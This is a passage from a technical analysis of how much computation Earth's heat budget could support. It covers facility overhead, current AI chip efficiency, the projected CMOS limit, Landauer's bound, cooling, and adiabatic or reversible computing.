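People, industry and machines all draw on the same heat budget, so physics does not determine the share that goes to computing. If all other energy use stayed at today's 20 TW, computing could take 96% of the 500 TW. If ten billion people used energy at the level Weinberg and Hammond projected, computing could take 60%. The running example uses 50%, which leaves 250 TW for other uses, more than twelve times today's energy use.

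Robots could use much of that half. Forethought estimated how many humanoid robots Earth could support, assuming that energy, not raw materials, would be the constraint. It took 5% of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight hitting Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts, and assumed that each robot runs on 100 W, like a human body. That gives about 10¹⁴ robots, which is over 12,000 for every person alive and a billion times Forethought's estimate of the number built so far.

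Those robots would use 10,000 TW, twenty times the whole heat budget. Solar panels delivering 40 W/m² would have to cover 250 million km² to power them, which is more than all the land on Earth. Within the 250 TW of heat left for other uses, fission plants could supply 83 TW of electricity. That would be enough for about 800 billion robots, or 100 per person, if nothing else used any of it. So even a far smaller robot population would compete with data centers for the heat budget.

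AI might also free some of the budget by making other activities more efficient. Zhu and Zhu propose judging AI by how much heat it saves elsewhere for each joule it uses, and give the example of computing better routes for cargo ships. Such savings could help a great deal at today's scale, but even eliminating all current human energy use would free only 4% of a 500 TW budget. Zhu and Zhu also expect unrestrained growth in AI to overtake the savings.

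### Facility overhead

The data-center industry measures facility overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which can't be lower than 1. Koomey explains in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* that a PUE of 1.2 means each kilowatt-hour used for computing comes with another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power distribution.

Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.52 in its latest survey, counting small old sites as much as huge new ones. Weighting sites by capacity lowers the average to 1.36, and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or less. Google reports 1.09 for its whole fleet in 2025, close to the 1.1 in the running example. Since terawatt-scale computing would need almost entirely new buildings, a value near the best current practice is reasonable. Lowering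 PUE from 1.1 to a perfect 1.0 would add only 10% to the power at the chips.

The power counted as computing in PUE also runs memory, network equipment and the fans inside servers. The 75 TW "at the chips" is therefore the power for complete computers, so applying the efficiency of the processor alone would overstate how much computation it could support.

### Making and replacing chips

Manufacturing adds to the heat from computing, especially if operators replace their chips every few years. Kolasi reports in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* that the chipmaker TSMC alone uses roughly 10% of Taiwan's electricity. Taiwan uses a little under 300 terawatt-hours a year, so TSMC uses about 3 gigawatts. This figure shows the scale of the industry but not the energy needed to make one AI chip, because TSMC also makes chips for phones and other devices, and other companies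 make the memory and servers.

Emissions figures do not fill this gap. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* reports that emissions from Google's suppliers grew, but emissions depend on the fuels those suppliers use as well as how much energy they need.

An estimate requires knowing the energy spent on making a computer as a fraction of the electricity it uses over its life. If that fraction were 10%, as an illustration, replacing the computers in the running example would take a steady 7.5 TW. Fission plants supplying that power would release about 23 TW of heat. The running example counts chip factories as industry, so this heat would come out of the 250 TW for other uses. Replacing computers twice as often would double this heat.

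### Power at the chips in the running example

With all three corrections, the calculation is

500 TW × 0.5 ÷ (3 × 1.1) = 75.8 TW,

or about 75 TW. The table changes one choice at a time, except in the row that removes all three corrections.

| Choice | s | m | u | Power at the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 76 TW |
| Computing gets a tenth of the budget | 0.1 | 3 | 1.1 | 15 TW |
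| Computing gets nine-tenths | 0.9 | 3 | 1.1 | 136 TW |
| Today's average data center | 0.5 | 3 | 1.52 | 55 TW |
| Power plants with 50% efficiency | 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 114 TW |
| Solar panels on pale ground | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 182 TW |
| No corrections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 TW |
| Solar panels on ground reflecting 15% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 909 TW |

Multiplying the heat budget directly by operations per joule is the same as using the 500 TW row. This calculation assumes that computing uses the whole budget, that each watt of electricity adds exactly one watt of heat and that data centers have no overhead. The result is 6.6 times the running example's. The 909 TW in the last row exceeds the heat budget because the ground would have absorbed most of that energy anyway, but it requires the 25 million km² of panels calculated above.

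## Operations per joule: today's chips and the limit of their technology

Energy efficiency, in FLOP per joule, is the last factor in the central formula. At their rated peak, leading AI chips perform about 2 trillion FP16 operations or up to 15 trillion FP4 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS, the transistor technology these chips use, could eventually reach about 290 trillion FP16 operations per joule. By another estimate, CMOS has much less room to improve.

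### Rated efficiency

A chip's rated efficiency is its peak number of operations per second divided by its maximum power. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a peak of 989.4 trillion FP16 operations per second and a maximum power of 700 W, which gives 1.4 trillion operations per joule. The table compares it with later Nvidia chips, in trillions of operations per joule.

| Chip | Maximum power | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
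|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | none |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |

Nvidia publishes the maximum power of the H100 and Blackwell Ultra and their speeds in the smaller formats. The B200's figures and Blackwell Ultra's FP16 speed come from Verda, a cloud-computing company. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin list its speeds but not its power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the power at 2.3 kW, up from 1.8 kW earlier. At the same speeds, Rubin would be 28% more efficient at 1.8 kW.

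Nearly all the recent improvement is in the smaller formats. Rubin's FP16 efficiency is 23% above the H100's but lower than the B200's. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that Rubin's FP4 and FP8 speeds are about 3.5 times those of the previous generation, while its FP16 speed is about 1.6 times. Other companies' chips are in the same range. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 2.1 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule for Meta's in-house MTIA chip. Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP/J therefore fits FP4 but is four to seven times too high for FP16.

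Specification sheets often quote "sparse" speeds, which count operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Nvidia lists 360 quadrillion FP16 operations per second for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, or 5 quadrillion per chip. This is twice the "dense" speed, which counts only operations the chip performs. Rubin's headline FP4 speed of 50 quadrillion is also sparse, and its dense speed is 35 quadrillion. The table uses dense speeds, as should any estimate of the heat-limited bound.

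Nvidia also gives figures for a whole data center with 40,000 Rubin chips in 100 MW, which works out to 1.6 × 10¹² FP16 or 1.4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule. These figures already include cooling and other overhead, so dividing by u would count the overhead twice. They are probably optimistic, because 100 MW allows 2,500 W per chip. If every chip drew 2,300 W, only 200 W per chip would remain for other processors, networking and cooling. The chips would probably have to run below maximum power, so they could not all reach their peak speed.

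### Peak speed and delivered work

A chip reaches its peak speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy in every clock cycle. Its utilization is the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that real workloads almost never reach the peak.

Chips run below their peak speed mainly because their arithmetic units often have to wait for data. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, or about 1.7 trillion FP16 numbers. To stay fully busy, it must use each number it reads in about 590 operations. When a language model writes text for a single user, it uses most of its stored numbers in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each word or part of a word. Utilization would then be about 0.3%. Operators raise it by serving many users at once and using each number read from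 memory for all of them.

Nvidia's H200 shows how much a chip's output can depend on its memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but produces up to 1.9 times as much text with one large model. Its memory is only 1.4 times as fast as the H100's, so its larger memory capacity probably also helped by letting it serve more users at once.

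Moving data also uses more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list typical costs in femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | about 150 fJ |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as about 530 FP16 operations. Sending it to another chip uses as much energy as 100 to 1,000 operations, and large models have to exchange data this way because they run on many chips at once. Even at its peak, the H100 uses about 700 fJ per operation, and only about a fifth of that goes to arithmetic.

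Memory has long improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory speed doubled every 4.1 years and computing speed every 2.3 years. The newest chips partly break this pattern. Rubin's memory is 5.7 times as fast as the H100's, while its arithmetic is four times as fast in FP16 but almost nine times as fast in FP8.

Low utilization reduces operations per joule, though by less than it reduces speed, because a chip draws less power while waiting. Suppose a Rubin chip runs at 40% of its peak speed while drawing 80% of its maximum power. It then runs at half its rated efficiency, or about 0.9 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule. The running example's figure of 10¹² is therefore reasonable for delivered work on current chips.

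The work a chip does per joule can also grow faster than its rated efficiency. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the work of AI coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. Forkast reports that a rack of Blackwell Ultra chips served 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200. Blackwell Ultra's rated efficiency in FP4 is less than four times the H200's in FP8. If each agent needed the same number of operations on both systems, Blackwell Ultra achieved over five times as large a share of its rated operations per joule as the H200 did.

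Such a gain cannot continue for long, because a chip cannot exceed its peak. The gain also depends on the whole system. An eight-chip AMD system that Artificial Analysis set up without AMD's help served only 3,551 agents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also shows delivered work growing faster than chip ratings worldwide. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

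### How fast efficiency is improving

The usual estimate is that chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a figure Epoch AI published in October 2024. At this rate, efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. Its example supports the slower rate, because the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of about 32% a year.

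These rates are peak ratings rather than the rates chips deliver in use. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of over 180 AI chips, takes its performance figures mainly from makers' datasheets.

The rate of improvement also depends heavily on whether the number format stays the same. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, rated efficiency grew about 5% a year in FP16 and 28% a year in FP8. Comparing the H100 in FP8 with Rubin in FP4 gives 52% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that much of the recent gain comes from using fewer bits per number.

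The gains from using fewer bits per number are almost used up. Epoch AI estimates that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but notes that common AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Future gains will have to come mainly from better transistors, wires and chip designs. Progress has slowed since 2000. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 1.5 years for 1946–2000 and 2.7 years since then.

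### A model of the CMOS limit

To estimate how far CMOS can go, Ho and colleagues add up the energy that a highly optimized chip would need for one 4-bit operation. The energy has two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

E = Q<sub>S</sub> × N<sub>T</sub> + C<sub>L</sub> × L × N × V².

Dividing 1 by E gives operations per joule. The model uses these ranges:

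| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Q<sub>S</sub> | Heat from switching one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| N<sub>T</sub> | Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C<sub>L</sub> | Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| N | Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

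Ho and colleagues base their range for the energy per switch on Landauer's principle. A transistor that used only the minimum energy would make frequent errors, so they multiply it by 10 to 100 for reliability. They then widen the range slightly to cover other published estimates.

**Number of switches.** A simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers needs 368 transistors, which better design might reduce to about 300. Typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so about 30 of the 300 would switch. The upper value of 3,000 allows ten times as many transistors, to cover control and other overhead, and assumes that they all switch.

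A wire's capacitance is the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt. Charging and discharging the wire produces heat equal to its capacitance times the voltage squared. Capacitance per metre has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m for at least 15 years. Better insulation between wires could reduce it by a factor of about four at most, so the tenfold reduction at the low end of the range is optimistic.

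**Length and number of wires.** The model assumes that each transistor switch charges one wire. Ho and colleagues estimate an average wire length of about 240 nanometres (nm) per transistor on the H100. This is five times the 48 nm spacing between transistor gates (the parts that turn the current on and off) in a comparable manufacturing process. An industry roadmap projects a spacing of 38 nm by 2037, which gives the upper value of 190 nm for wire length. For the lower value, the model assumes a spacing of 2.5 nm, about five times the 0.5 nm repeat distance of a silicon crystal.

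Today's chips run at about 0.7 V. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 V, but at such low voltages they no longer turn off properly. In calculations for practical circuits, the most efficient voltage is near 0.2 V.

At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, an operation takes 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J each, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J. The wires use another 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J. The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ J per operation, or 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

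Ho and colleagues also leave out leakage current, which they calculate would be 10 to 100 times smaller than the other losses at their best-guess efficiency. This holds only if the voltage stays high enough, which is doubtful near the low end of their voltage range.

### The result and its uncertainty

None of the six values is known exactly, so Ho and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen values. They draw each value from a log-uniform distribution, which makes every factor of ten within its range equally likely. They also let the values vary together to different degrees, since capacitance, wire length and voltage may depend on one another in unknown ways.

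The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. This is lower than the value calculated from the middle of the ranges because the total energy is high whenever either the transistors or the wires use a lot. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so one standard deviation either way covers roughly 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

To convert the limit to FP16, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 16 then takes 16 times as much energy, so the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The limit is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so it could be about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, close to the range of 50 to 1,000 that they give in their summary.

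They interpret the central result as a 50% chance that improvement will stop before reaching 207 times the H100's efficiency. That probability depends on ranges they chose largely by judgement. Their table appears to contain a misprint. It gives a maximum of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule when only the wires use energy, but the listed values multiply out to 1.3 × 10¹⁹, which agrees with a figure elsewhere in the paper.

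### Precision, memory and excluded designs

The conversion to FP16 is uncertain because only the multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, while wires and memory grow linearly. On real chips, the difference between formats is less than a factor of 16. The B200 performs four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP16, and Rubin about nine times as many, though these ratios partly reflect how Nvidia divides the chip between formats. With a ratio of four, the limit would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per joule, over 800 times the H100.

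The estimate is too optimistic for a complete computer because Ho and colleagues take the wire length from inside the arithmetic unit and leave out the much longer path to main memory. At their limit, one FP4 operation uses 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ J. Reading one bit from main memory today typically uses as much energy as 23,000 such operations.

Rubin, running at full speed with its memory fully busy, performs about 230 FP4 operations for each bit it reads. If reading a bit still took 5,000 fJ, a chip with this ratio could not exceed 4.6 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, however efficient its arithmetic became. That is three times Rubin's rating and a hundredth of the modelled limit. The 5,000 fJ figure is illustrative and newer memory may use less, but computers could approach the modelled limit only if memory became far more efficient or programs reused their data much more.

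Applying the CMOS limit to all 75 TW in the running example therefore gives a total that real computers would probably fall short of.

Ho and colleagues exclude several designs that could exceed their limit. One is in-memory computing, which avoids much of the data traffic by performing operations where the data is stored. They also exclude analog computing, optical connections within chips, new materials such as carbon nanotubes, and reversible computing, which recovers energy that ordinary chips lose as heat.

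### Michael Frank's estimate

Michael Frank, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, expects much less improvement. In the symposium talk *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimated that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten below its ultimate limit in low-level energy efficiency.

The talk measures the energy of one signal in a logic circuit, including the wires and the other transistors it has to drive. According to the industry roadmap, this energy will fall by about half and level off at around 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J by about 2030. Another fourfold reduction, for a total improvement of about eight times, would bring it to the level where thermal noise, the random motion of electrons, becomes a problem. Elsewhere the talk gives a range of 2 to 12 times, depending on how far engineers can lower the voltage.

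Frank's tenfold limit leaves out the number of signals each operation needs, which chip and system designers can reduce separately, so it is not directly comparable with the 207-fold limit. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers, ASCI Red from 1997 and Frontier from 2022. Efficiency rose about 42,000-fold between them, with better devices contributing a factor of 200 and better architecture a factor of 208. If architecture could improve another twentyfold, a tenfold gain in devices would produce a 200-fold gain overall, close to the result from Ho and colleagues.

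That agreement would be a coincidence, because Ho and colleagues expect most of the improvement to come from devices. If 10% of the H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle, an FP16 operation takes about 14,800 switches at 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J each, compared with roughly 4,800 switches at 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J each at the modelled limit. The number of switches falls threefold, while the energy per switch falls almost seventyfold. The two estimates of how much devices can improve therefore differ by about a factor of seven.

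Most of the difference comes from the wires. Frank and Edwards estimate that, with wiring and other loads included, a logic signal takes 30 to 40 times as much energy as the transistors alone. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, wires only double the energy.

The two estimates are closer when both use similar wires. With a wire length of 190 nm, today's capacitance and a supply voltage of 0.245 V, the formula from Ho and colleagues gives an energy per switch about 20 times lower than the H100's. This is fairly close to the 12-fold reduction at the top of Frank and Edwards's range, which also relies on lower voltages. The difference between the estimates therefore depends mainly on whether engineers can make wires much shorter, and with lower capacitance, than the roadmap expects.

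A roadmap describes what the industry plans to build, so it is weak evidence of what might be possible after 2037. Frank's tenfold figure is the better guide to the next decade or so, and the 207-fold figure is more useful as a ceiling on what CMOS might ever achieve. Frank also develops reversible computing and used the talk to argue for it, so he had a reason to stress the limits of conventional chips.

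### When improvement would reach the limit

If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, the time needed to use up a given factor of improvement is

t = ln(factor) ÷ ln(1 + g).

If efficiency grows 40% a year, a 207-fold increase would take ln 207 ÷ ln 1.4 = 5.33 ÷ 0.336, or about 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, efficiency would reach the limit around 2038. The next table repeats the calculation from Rubin and adds the slower growth rate of 29% a year.

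| Starting point | Room for improvement | At 40% a year | At 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in FP16, 2022 | 207 times | 16 years (2038) | 21 years (2043) |
| Rubin in FP16, 2026 | 170 times | 15 years (2041) | 20 years (2046) |
| Rubin in FP4, 2026 | 310 times | 17 years (2043) | 22 years (2048) |

Starting the calculation from Rubin gives a later date because FP16 efficiency has grown more slowly than the trend. Four years of 40% annual growth from the H100 would have reached 5.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule by 2026, but the best chip in the first table reaches 2.3 × 10¹².

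Uncertainty about the limit affects the amount of computing more than the date when chips reach the limit. If efficiency grows 40% a year, a limit five times higher or lower moves that date by only about five years. The growth rate affects the date more. If FP16 efficiency kept improving at the 5% a year seen between the H100 and Rubin, reaching the limit would take about a century.

Chips would reach Frank's tenfold limit sooner. This limit applies only to devices, whose efficiency grew by 23.6% a year between the two supercomputers. At that rate, a tenfold improvement from 2023 would take 11 years, until about 2034. All these dates assume steady growth up to the limit, but progress would probably slow as chips approached it.

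## Operations per joule beyond ordinary chips

A computer that erases about ten bits in each 8-bit operation cannot exceed about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule at room temperature, roughly four million times the rating of Nvidia's Rubin in the same format. Working devices would fall far short of this limit because fast, reliable switching takes much more than the minimum energy. Reversible computers could in principle exceed the limit by not erasing bits, but the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own energy-recycling supply used only about 30% less energy than an ordinary circuit.

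### The ceiling from Landauer's principle

At 300 K, Landauer's principle allows 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought rounds this to 3 × 10²⁰ and assumes ten erasures per 8-bit operation:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures/J ÷ 10 erasures/FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

The figure of ten bits erased per 8-bit operation is a rough estimate. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases eight bits, and Forethought adds two more for intermediate steps. By the same reasoning, an FP4 operation erases about five bits and an FP16 operation about twenty, which gives ceilings of 6 × 10¹⁹ and 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

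Ordinary circuits erase far more than ten bits per operation because they use many logic gates, and each gate can erase up to one bit when it overwrites its previous output. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit integers has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, or about 320 gates. At one bit per gate, the ceiling falls to about 10¹⁸ operations per joule. Floating-point circuits have smaller multipliers but need extra gates to align and round numbers, so this count is only a rough guide.

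To erase only ten bits per operation, a chip would have to carry out each operation's internal steps reversibly and discard only the leftover inputs. Forethought presents 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule as a limit for non-reversible computing, but reaching it would require some reversible logic.

The estimate of ten erasures per operation can also be too high, because it assumes that the computer discards both inputs after every operation. AI models mostly multiply large matrices, which uses each number in many operations. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes 2 billion operations on 2 million input numbers. If the computer did all the intermediate steps reversibly and then erased the inputs, it would erase 16 million bits, or 0.008 per operation. The 3 × 10¹⁹ ceiling therefore depends on an assumption about computer design as well as physics.

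### The cost of reliability and speed

If a signal has energy E, the chance that thermal noise flips it is roughly e<sup>−E/k<sub>B</sub>T</sup>, so keeping the error probability below p requires

E ≥ k<sub>B</sub>T ln(1/p).

A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second makes about 3 × 10²⁷ switches a year. To average less than one error a year, it needs 63 k<sub>B</sub>T per signal, about 90 times the Landauer minimum. If it can tolerate one error in 10¹⁵ switches, it still needs 50 times the minimum.

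Frank and Edwards estimate that the energy of a single transistor channel, the path that carries the current, will be about 30 k<sub>B</sub>T in 2028, over 40 times the Landauer minimum. Wires and other loads multiply this by 30 to 40, so a complete logic signal will need well over 1,000 times the minimum.

The next table combines these energies with the two counts of erasures to give 8-bit operations per joule, assuming that the chip loses the whole signal energy at each erasure.

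| Energy per erasure | 10 erasures per operation | 320 erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer minimum | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 40 times the minimum | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 times the minimum | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

The lowest value is close to the CMOS limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule if energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. The CMOS limit is far below the Landauer ceiling mainly because ordinary gates erase about 30 times as many bits as the ceiling assumes and each signal takes about 1,000 times the minimum energy.

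Faster computation also takes more energy. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, explains that erasing a bit at exactly the Landauer minimum would take infinitely long. She estimates that conventional computers use around 10⁸ times the minimum to run reliably and fast. That is about as much energy as the H100 uses for a whole FP8 operation.

Any chip that leaks current has a speed below which slowing it further raises its energy per operation, because more current leaks through its transistors during each operation. Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, models this trade-off for a projected AI chip and finds that the best clock frequency is 2.36 GHz, a figure that applies only to the modeled design.

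### Why colder chips do not escape the bound

The Landauer minimum is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 4 K could erase a bit for a 75th of the energy needed at 300 K. But a refrigerator has to carry the heat from the cold chip to the warm surroundings. Removing heat Q from a chip at temperature T<sub>C</sub> and releasing it at T<sub>H</sub> takes at least this much work, by the Carnot limit:

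W = Q × (T<sub>H</sub>/T<sub>C</sub> − 1).

The work also ends up as heat, so the surroundings receive Q + W = Q × T<sub>H</sub>/T<sub>C</sub>. For one erased bit, Q is k<sub>B</sub>T<sub>C</sub> ln 2, and the total is

k<sub>B</sub>T<sub>C</sub> ln 2 × T<sub>H</sub>/T<sub>C</sub> = k<sub>B</sub>T<sub>H</sub> ln 2.

The chip's temperature cancels out, so the minimum energy is the same as for a chip at the temperature of its surroundings. Only colder surroundings would lower it, and releasing the heat at 250 K during a polar winter would save only a sixth.

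Real refrigerators make cold computing less efficient than this. If a large helium plant reaches 30% of the Carnot efficiency, each joule released at 4 K becomes about 250 joules of heat outside, compared with 75 for a perfect refrigerator. Some quantum computers need temperatures of thousandths of a kelvin, where Potapov estimates that each joule becomes far more than 1,000.

The energy needed for refrigeration would greatly reduce the advantage claimed for a superconducting memory bit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports that the bit runs at −269 °C (about 4 K) and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy at that temperature, for a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. A perfect refrigerator would reduce that advantage to about 14,000-fold, and one at 30% of Carnot efficiency would reduce it to about 4,000-fold. That would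 still be a large gain, but the comparison covers only a single bit, not the circuits needed to control and read it.

Cooling saves energy when it reduces other losses by more than the refrigerator adds. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) considers cooling transistors so they can run at 0.4 V instead of 1 V, which cuts the energy per switch about sixfold. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, a perfect refrigerator would bring the total heat to 3.9 times the chip's own, leaving a small net gain. A refrigerator at 30% of Carnot efficiency would bring it to almost 11 times, causing a net loss. The central formula should count the refrigerator's electricity only once, in either the facility overhead or the FLOP/J figure.

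### How adiabatic switching recovers energy

A signal needs a lot of energy to stand out from noise, but it does not have to lose that energy as heat. An ordinary chip switches the full voltage V at once, which drives a rush of current. It therefore loses ½CV² as heat each time it charges or discharges a wire of capacitance C.

Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, so the wire's voltage stays close to it throughout. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a paper on software for designing such circuits, gives the loss as

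E = (RC/T) × CV²,

where R is the resistance of the path and T is the duration of the voltage ramp, which must be much longer than RC. Doubling T halves the current and cuts the heat per second to a quarter. The current flows for twice as long, so the total heat halves. With T at 100 times RC, the loss is 0.01 CV², a fiftieth of the loss in an ordinary circuit. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the power supply for reuse.

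A chip can recover the charge on a wire only if it still has the information the wire represents, because it has to open a path back to the supply that matches the stored value. Erasing a bit in an adiabatic gate therefore dissipates a full CV², according to Thornton, who puts the switching energy of CMOS at about a million times the Landauer minimum. So reversible logic has a practical use even at energies far above Landauer's limit.

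A reversible computer typically copies its result and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate values, which roughly doubles the number of steps. It also needs extra memory for those values, but Earley notes that the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to run any ordinary program reversibly without an excessive amount. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out that logical reversibility alone does not save energy, because a computer can preserve all its information and still waste its signal energy.

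### More computation from the same heat

In an adiabatic computer, the energy lost per operation is proportional to speed. Let each device perform f operations per second and lose cf joules per operation, where c is its loss constant. Its power is then cf². For N devices, the total heat P and the total rate of operations are

P = Ncf² and rate = Nf.

Solving the first equation for f gives f = √(P/Nc), so

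rate = √(NP/c).

With the heat fixed, four times as many devices, each running at half speed, perform twice as many operations per second in total. A hundredfold gain takes 10,000 times as many devices. In this idealized model, a limit on heat does not limit computation, because adding devices and slowing them down can always increase the total.

In the central formula, the number of operations grows in proportion to the heat budget. Under the square-root law, a hundred times as much heat allows only ten times as much computing from the same hardware. Efficiency in FLOP/J then equals √(N/Pc), so it varies with both the hardware and the heat instead of being a fixed property of the chip. A FLOP/J figure for a reversible chip is therefore incomplete without the speed at which it applies.

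Earley, who later co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire, told the science site FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy to a quarter. That is true of power, but the energy per operation only halves. Two chips at half speed therefore do as many operations per second as one chip at full speed, using half the power.

Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* derives the maximum speed of a computer that can shed only a limited amount of heat per square metre of its surface. This speed is proportional to the surface area A for an irreversible computer and to √(AV) for a reversible one, where V is the volume. Making a spherical computer ten times wider can therefore make it 100 times faster if it is irreversible and about 316 times faster if it is reversible. On Earth, the heat budget corresponds to the surface area and the amount of hardware to the volume.

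### What limits slow hardware

**Leakage and manufacturing.** The square-root law breaks down when each device also produces some heat that does not depend on its speed. Call this fixed heat b, in watts. The number of operations per joule is then

f ÷ (cf² + b),

which is highest when cf² = b, where it equals 1 ÷ (2√(bc)). Slowing the devices further wastes energy, so a heat cap again sets a fixed ceiling on computation. Leakage is one source of fixed heat. Frank and Edwards accordingly let it reach half of the total power in their model of adiabatic chips, the point of greatest efficiency.

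Frank and Edwards' model suggests that adiabatic CMOS could reach about 10⁻¹⁹ J per switch, or 34 times the Landauer minimum. Ordinary CMOS at the end of the industry's roadmap would use about 2,400 times as much, but ordinary CMOS at its most efficient voltage would use only about 100 times as much. The result applies to chips limited to 0.01 W each, so it would take 230,000 of them to use as much power as one Rubin. Frank and Edwards call their results preliminary, and the model leaves out leakage through the transistors' gates and the extra circuits that reversible designs need.

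Manufacturing has the same effect as leakage, because the heat from making a device, spread over its life, does not fall when the device runs slowly. Suppose this heat is a tenth of the device's power at full speed. The best speed is then about a third of full speed, and the total heat per operation falls by a factor of only 1.7. A hundredfold reduction would require manufacturing to add no more than 0.0025% of the full-speed power. Slow hardware would therefore have to take very little energy to make or last for a very long time.

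**Cost.** *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) makes a similar argument about money. Hardware needs grow roughly in proportion to the energy saved per operation, so further savings aren't worthwhile once the hardware costs more than the power originally did. At today's prices, a $30,000 chip that draws 1 kW for five years uses about $3,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners would therefore have little reason to replace one fast chip with several slow ones unless a heat limit made power much more expensive.

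Adiabatic chips need a power supply that recovers energy every cycle, usually by moving it between capacitors and inductors. The supply's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. A design from Frank's group reached a Q of about 3,000 in simulation, which means it loses 0.2% per cycle and limits energy savings to roughly 500-fold. DeBenedictis considers losses in the inductor the main obstacle to commercial use. Nearly as much power flows in and out of a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the inductor has to handle all of it.

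DeBenedictis proposes superconducting kinetic inductors, which store energy in the motion of charge carriers and take up less space than ordinary inductors. He calculates that one layer of them could supply Horse Ridge, a 4 × 4 mm control chip for quantum computers. Chips like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

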